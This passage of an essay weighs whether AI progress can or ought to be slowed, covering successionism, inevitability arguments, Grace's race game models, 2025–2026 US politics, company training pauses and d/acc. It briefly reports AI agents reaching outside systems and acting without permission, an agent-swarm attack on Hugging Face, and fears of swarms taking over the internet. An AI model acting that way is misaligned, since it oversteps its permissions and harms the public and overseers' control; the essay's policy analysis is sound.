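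A reader of Hanson's post replied that it doesn't matter how broadly the word "descendant" can be defined. People care about human children because of their instincts and traditions, and nothing obliges them to extend this feeling to everything else that fits a definition. Even if people who do extend it will have more influence on the future, as Hanson might say, that isn't a reason to share the feeling.

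Hanson also says that the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants". An AI that wiped out humanity would fail this test. By his own standard, people should want to know whether an AI will harm their children before they accept it as a descendant.

### Accelerationists who want a tool

Most accelerationists don't seem to want a successor to humanity. Hammond thinks most people who adopt the e/acc label are just expressing optimism that AI will be a tool for people. Andreessen and Sacks both want humans to stay in charge, and the White House's race with China would be pointless if machines then took over from the winner.

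Altman's position has changed, at least in tone. In a 2017 essay that FAI quotes, he wrote that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He thought people could either serve as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or merge with it successfully. By November 2026, he and Brockman were insisting that people must remain in control.

Some people in the AI industry are successionists, but nobody has counted them. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline is stronger than the article, in which Landymore writes that some of them are "actually pretty okay" with AI subjugating or replacing people. Someone can be willing to accept an outcome without hoping for it, though that willingness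 may make them less careful to prevent it.

Hammond thinks the optimists haven't followed the movement's ideas to their conclusion. If companies and markets already use people for purposes of their own, as Verdon suggests in his notes, Hammond sees no reason why an economy of superintelligences would serve people any better. An optimist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Verdon's theory, which many optimists have probably never read. But she would then agree with most people who worry about AI that humans should stay in charge, and she would have to show that humans could control machines far more capable than themselves.

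## Whether the pace of AI can be chosen

An unknown future is easiest to embrace if nobody can avoid it. Cowen relied on the claim that the long calm is ending whatever people do. Many people in the AI industry go further and believe that competition has already determined roughly when superintelligence will arrive. There is little point in arguing about the best speed if they are right, but even if they are wrong, they may help bring about the race they predict.

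### The case for inevitability

A company that slows down may lose customers, investors and staff to companies that don't. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the leader stopped for a year, it would probably fall behind, and the world would get equally powerful AI only a few months later than otherwise.

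Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the three founders of Mechanize, go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. They think people are wrong to picture humanity as a ship's captain who can choose a course.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium with electricity. British and German engineers first ran jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had developed separately for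 more than 10,000 years. When the two societies met in 1519, both had irrigation, currency, the number zero and officials who collected taxes.

Simultaneous discovery shows that an invention rarely depends on one person, so a single researcher who resigns probably won't prevent the invention. It shows much less about what would happen if all the likely inventors held back, since Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently invented the same aluminum smelting process in 1886, were both trying to succeed. Their equipment was also fairly cheap, whereas only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI, and those companies depend on a handful of chipmakers. A government that wanted to slow AI would therefore have far fewer people to watch, though that may change as training gets cheaper.

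The comparison between civilisations is also selective. The Inca governed a large empire without writing, and people in ancient Mexico made wheeled toys but no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

Barnett and colleagues have a better argument, which is that countries struggle to refuse a technology when nothing else can do its job. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American limits on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they note that it would take decades to give any country an advantage. AI that could do whole jobs would give an advantage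 much sooner, because a company could build robots to clean a thousand rooms without hiring any cleaners.

They concede that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. This is a large concession in an argument about pace, because most people who want AI slowed are asking for delay and regulation. It would also cover Bostrom's brief pause just before deployment.

Inevitability alone is no reason to hurry, so Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation would be good. They promise medical cures, less pain and a greater capacity for joy. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller accepts that technology does much to determine what a society is like, but objects that they support their claim about the benefits of automation with only a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence.

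### Technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replies that people often hold back valuable technologies. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have restricted genetically modified food. Hardly any country pursues gene editing of babies, although no treaty coordinates this restraint, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried it. Progress can be slow even where nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

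Her medical examples are the least similar to AI. A country that delayed a vaccine didn't expect a rival to use that vaccine to conquer it. Some of her examples, such as strep A, also suggest that caution can be a terrible mistake.

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Nobody prevented the bomb from being invented, as Barnett and colleagues would point out, but treaties, inspections and American promises to defend allies persuaded most of the countries that could have built one not to. Inspectors can look for the large plants that enrich uranium. They could also find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but they would find it harder to tell what the computers inside were doing.

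The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. An agreement to slow AI would be open to the same kind of cheating.

Grace adds that no treaty is needed to stop people from building a technology that would ruin them. People all over the world avoid eating sand without any agreement, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If building superintelligence meant almost certain death, companies and governments that understood this would have no reason to race. But many companies and governments don't believe the danger is that great, and some might accept a moderate risk for a large enough reward.

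### Two companies and a choice

Suppose two companies must each choose between racing and pacing, which means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The table shows what each choice is worth to the company that makes it.

| | The other company paces | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a company thinks the other will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is above two-thirds. Both companies would like to pace together, but each needs to be fairly sure that the other will pace.

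Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market and the danger is small. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pacing for any p. So each company should race even if it is certain that the other will pace. Both end up with 2, although they could have had 4 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the version in the table a stag hunt.

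People who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about which of these games the companies are playing. Grace shows that the answer depends on the danger. In her example, each of two players has 10 units to lose, and building AI costs 1. If only one builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, there is a probability q that both lose everything. Building alone is therefore worth 9(1 − q) − 11q, or 9 − 20q, while each player gets 0 if neither builds. So if the other player holds back, building is better only when q is below 45 per cent. If the other player builds, building is better unless q is above 90 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, the figure Grace uses, each player should do whatever the other does.

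She says the numbers are made up, and they make extinction no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, building alone would be worth 9 − 110q, and two players who trusted each other should hold back at any risk above about 8 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would still see a prisoner's dilemma, but at 20 per cent they would see that trust could save both players.

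Trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose one racing company is enough to undo the benefit of pacing for the rest, and each of five rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of pacing. The chance that all five pace is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, which is below the two-thirds needed in the table. A law could help by changing the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 for racing would make pacing the better choice in both versions of the two-company game, whatever the other company did. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compulsory rules for a similar reason, since a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

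Even a company that expects its rival to race may do better by focusing on safety. In one of Grace's models, two rivals divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each one's safety work also benefits the other. When one rival spends nothing on safety and unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the other still does best by putting everything into safety. It will certainly lose the race, but it prefers a safer winner to a chance of winning with an unsafe system. Different numbers can reverse this result, so the model shows only that racing isn't obviously the selfish choice.

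### How believing in a race can start one

In the game in the table, suppose each company thinks the other is as likely to race as to pace. Pacing is then worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so both race. Each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to expect this, but both would have paced if they had trusted each other more. They are like the passengers in James's train robbery, who don't resist because each expects to resist alone.

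Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit coined the word "hyperstition" for a fiction or prediction that helps make itself real by changing what people do. Gordon Moore's forecast that chips would keep improving at a steady rate worked partly this way, because chipmakers used it as a timetable and feared falling behind. Land wrote about machine intelligence similarly, as a future that draws people into building it.

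Barnett and colleagues end by asking readers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable", and mention that Mechanize is hiring software engineers. An engineer who accepts their argument may take the job, reasoning that somebody else would do the work anyway, and each engineer who does so makes the forecast slightly more likely to come true.

A hopeful belief is less easily self-fulfilling. A company that wrongly trusts a rival gets 0, the worst result in the table. It needs evidence about what the rival is doing to justify raising its estimate of p.

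Countries have the same problem. American politicians often say the United States can't slow down because China wouldn't. Grace points out that if this is the only obstacle, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Bannon would rather remove China from the race. According to Texas Public Radio, he said at a conference in September 2026 that the United States should cut China off from every part of the AI industry.

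Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while working with its government on safety. These aims may conflict, because export controls give China a reason to distrust American proposals. But the controls could also lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more time to slow down before China caught up.

### The political record of 2025 and 2026

The White House has treated AI as a race since the start of Trump's second term. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety, and in July his administration published an action plan called "Winning the Race". The Senate was less eager to remove every limit, and voted 99 to 1 that same month to strip a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

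Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman founded the political fund Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Texas Public Radio says it supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want to regulate it. Its founders can't consistently believe that politics has no influence on the pace of AI. They could still believe that American laws would only give China the lead, but that is much narrower than the claim that the pace of AI is inevitable.

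In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He began with the harm that delay can do. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He wrote that he had still changed his mind about speed in the previous few months, because AI had begun to help substantially in building its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

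He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that the United States then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies.

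Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and, according to ETV Bharat, pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. Huang, like Trump, opposed a slowdown, and he argued for light regulation. Altman and Zuckerberg both accepted that a company should sometimes hold a model back, but they disagreed about whether companies should do this together.

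The White House has nevertheless accepted some measures that could make an agreement easier to check. Amodei notes in the second part of his essay that the voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies recommends measures like the outside evaluators he proposes. He also praises the administration for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Political support for rapid AI development may also weaken. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. States have passed most of the rules so far. The administration's allies want a federal law that would override those rules, but Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

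### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the autumn, after disclosing that their agents had reached outside systems and done things there without permission. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit reports that the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November until at least January. Amodei said this was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it.

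Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Some of Anthropic's actions were probably expensive. According to Diario TI, it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others, including leaders of its work on making models more capable.

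Critics have good reasons not to read too much into the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company had disclosed the delay to investors in October, before it listed its shares, and released several models during the autumn. Its share price rose by about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's second essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't panic.

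The pauses are evidence that a leading company can sometimes slow down despite competition. Pacing alone had a payoff of 0 in the two-company game, but Anthropic and OpenAI each seem to have expected to lose much less from a short delay than that payoff implies. A company whose rivals are a few months behind can also risk a delay of six weeks. Neither pause shows that a company would stop for a year while others caught up.

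They are weaker evidence that companies can coordinate. Each company made its own decision and could resume when it chose. In its November essay, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, and that kind of uncertainty makes racing attractive in the game. Competition law can make coordination harder, because a court may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as a cartel. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

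Anthropic and OpenAI have at least taken steps that could make trust easier. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which it regards as the closest thing to an IQ score for models. If every leading company published its perplexity results, each could see roughly how fast the others were advancing, although a dishonest company could publish late or leave out its best model.

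OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. Nobody can test whether OpenAI would keep that promise until doing so requires a major sacrifice.

### Choosing a direction

Some people accept that technology will keep advancing but think society can influence which technologies come first. Drago gives this answer to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He calls the policy differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It still allows a great deal of change.

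Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the idea more attractive to accelerationists in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He shared their admiration for technology but disliked how little they worried about its direction. He called his approach d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted faster work on vaccines, air filters that stop germs from spreading, secure software and ways to check facts without relying on one authority. Such tools protect people without making them trust a powerful government or company.

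The order in which technologies arrive can matter a lot. Suppose that terrorists will be able to make a new germ weapon in ten years and that a full defence will take twelve, leaving people exposed for two years. If only the work on the defence went one and a half times as fast, it would be ready in eight years, before the weapon. Accelerating everything is less reliable. If all the work went twice as fast, the weapon would arrive in five years and the defence in six, leaving people exposed for one year. But if four of the defence's twelve years were needed to install filters in buildings, and AI couldn't speed that up, the defence would take eight years and people would be exposed for three.

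The main difficulty with d/acc is that the same technology can often serve both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps engineers fix them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. The more general an AI's abilities are, the harder it is to speed up only the protective ones. Defences that work against human attackers might fail against a superintelligence that could think of attacks nobody had prepared for.

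Buterin took this problem more seriously in an update in January 2025. He suggested making people legally responsible for harm done with AI. If that wasn't enough, he suggested designing large AI chips to stop working unless international bodies approved them every week. In an emergency, those bodies could slow AI down by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This might give people time to prepare, but it would make an approach that began with distrust of central control depend on a very powerful form of it.

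The physicist Michael Nielsen came to the same subject through what he calls a personal crisis. After years of working on AI, he began to fear that science might eventually destroy civilisation, and he considered becoming an activist against AI and taking his book on neural networks offline. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) asks how people can keep the benefits of science while supplying enough safety. Nielsen is an optimist who regards creating that safety as part of the work of progress and doesn't assume it will appear by itself.

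Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, inexpensive instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But if one existed, and only one person in 100 million were willing to use it, that would still be about 80 people. He thinks superintelligence would make these recipes easier to find even if it obeyed its users perfectly, because some users would ask for them. He therefore thinks people focus too much on whether humans can control AI and too little on how much power it would give its users.

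In his view, whether a discovery is ruinous depends on the circumstances. A germ that would kill most of one population might be harmless to another with immunity, and a missile is less dangerous if a good shield already exists. The order in which things are discovered can therefore affect whether one of them causes a disaster, much as Buterin argues.

Nielsen admits that his belief in recipes for ruin rests partly on intuition. He suspects physicists find them plausible because they know how much power is hidden in ordinary matter, while economists lack that training. He says stronger evidence is hard to offer because someone who knew a detailed recipe would be foolish to publish it, and a person can't describe a danger that only a superintelligence could discover. This is a reasonable explanation for the missing evidence, but the evidence would also be missing if no such recipes existed.

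His account is hardest to apply if there is no defence against some recipes. The only protection would then be to suppress the research that leads to them, and someone would have to decide which research to suppress before anybody knew what it would find. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate. Von Neumann offered no general solution and recommended "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Those qualities take time to exercise, and he thought the speed of progress was itself a cause of the crisis.
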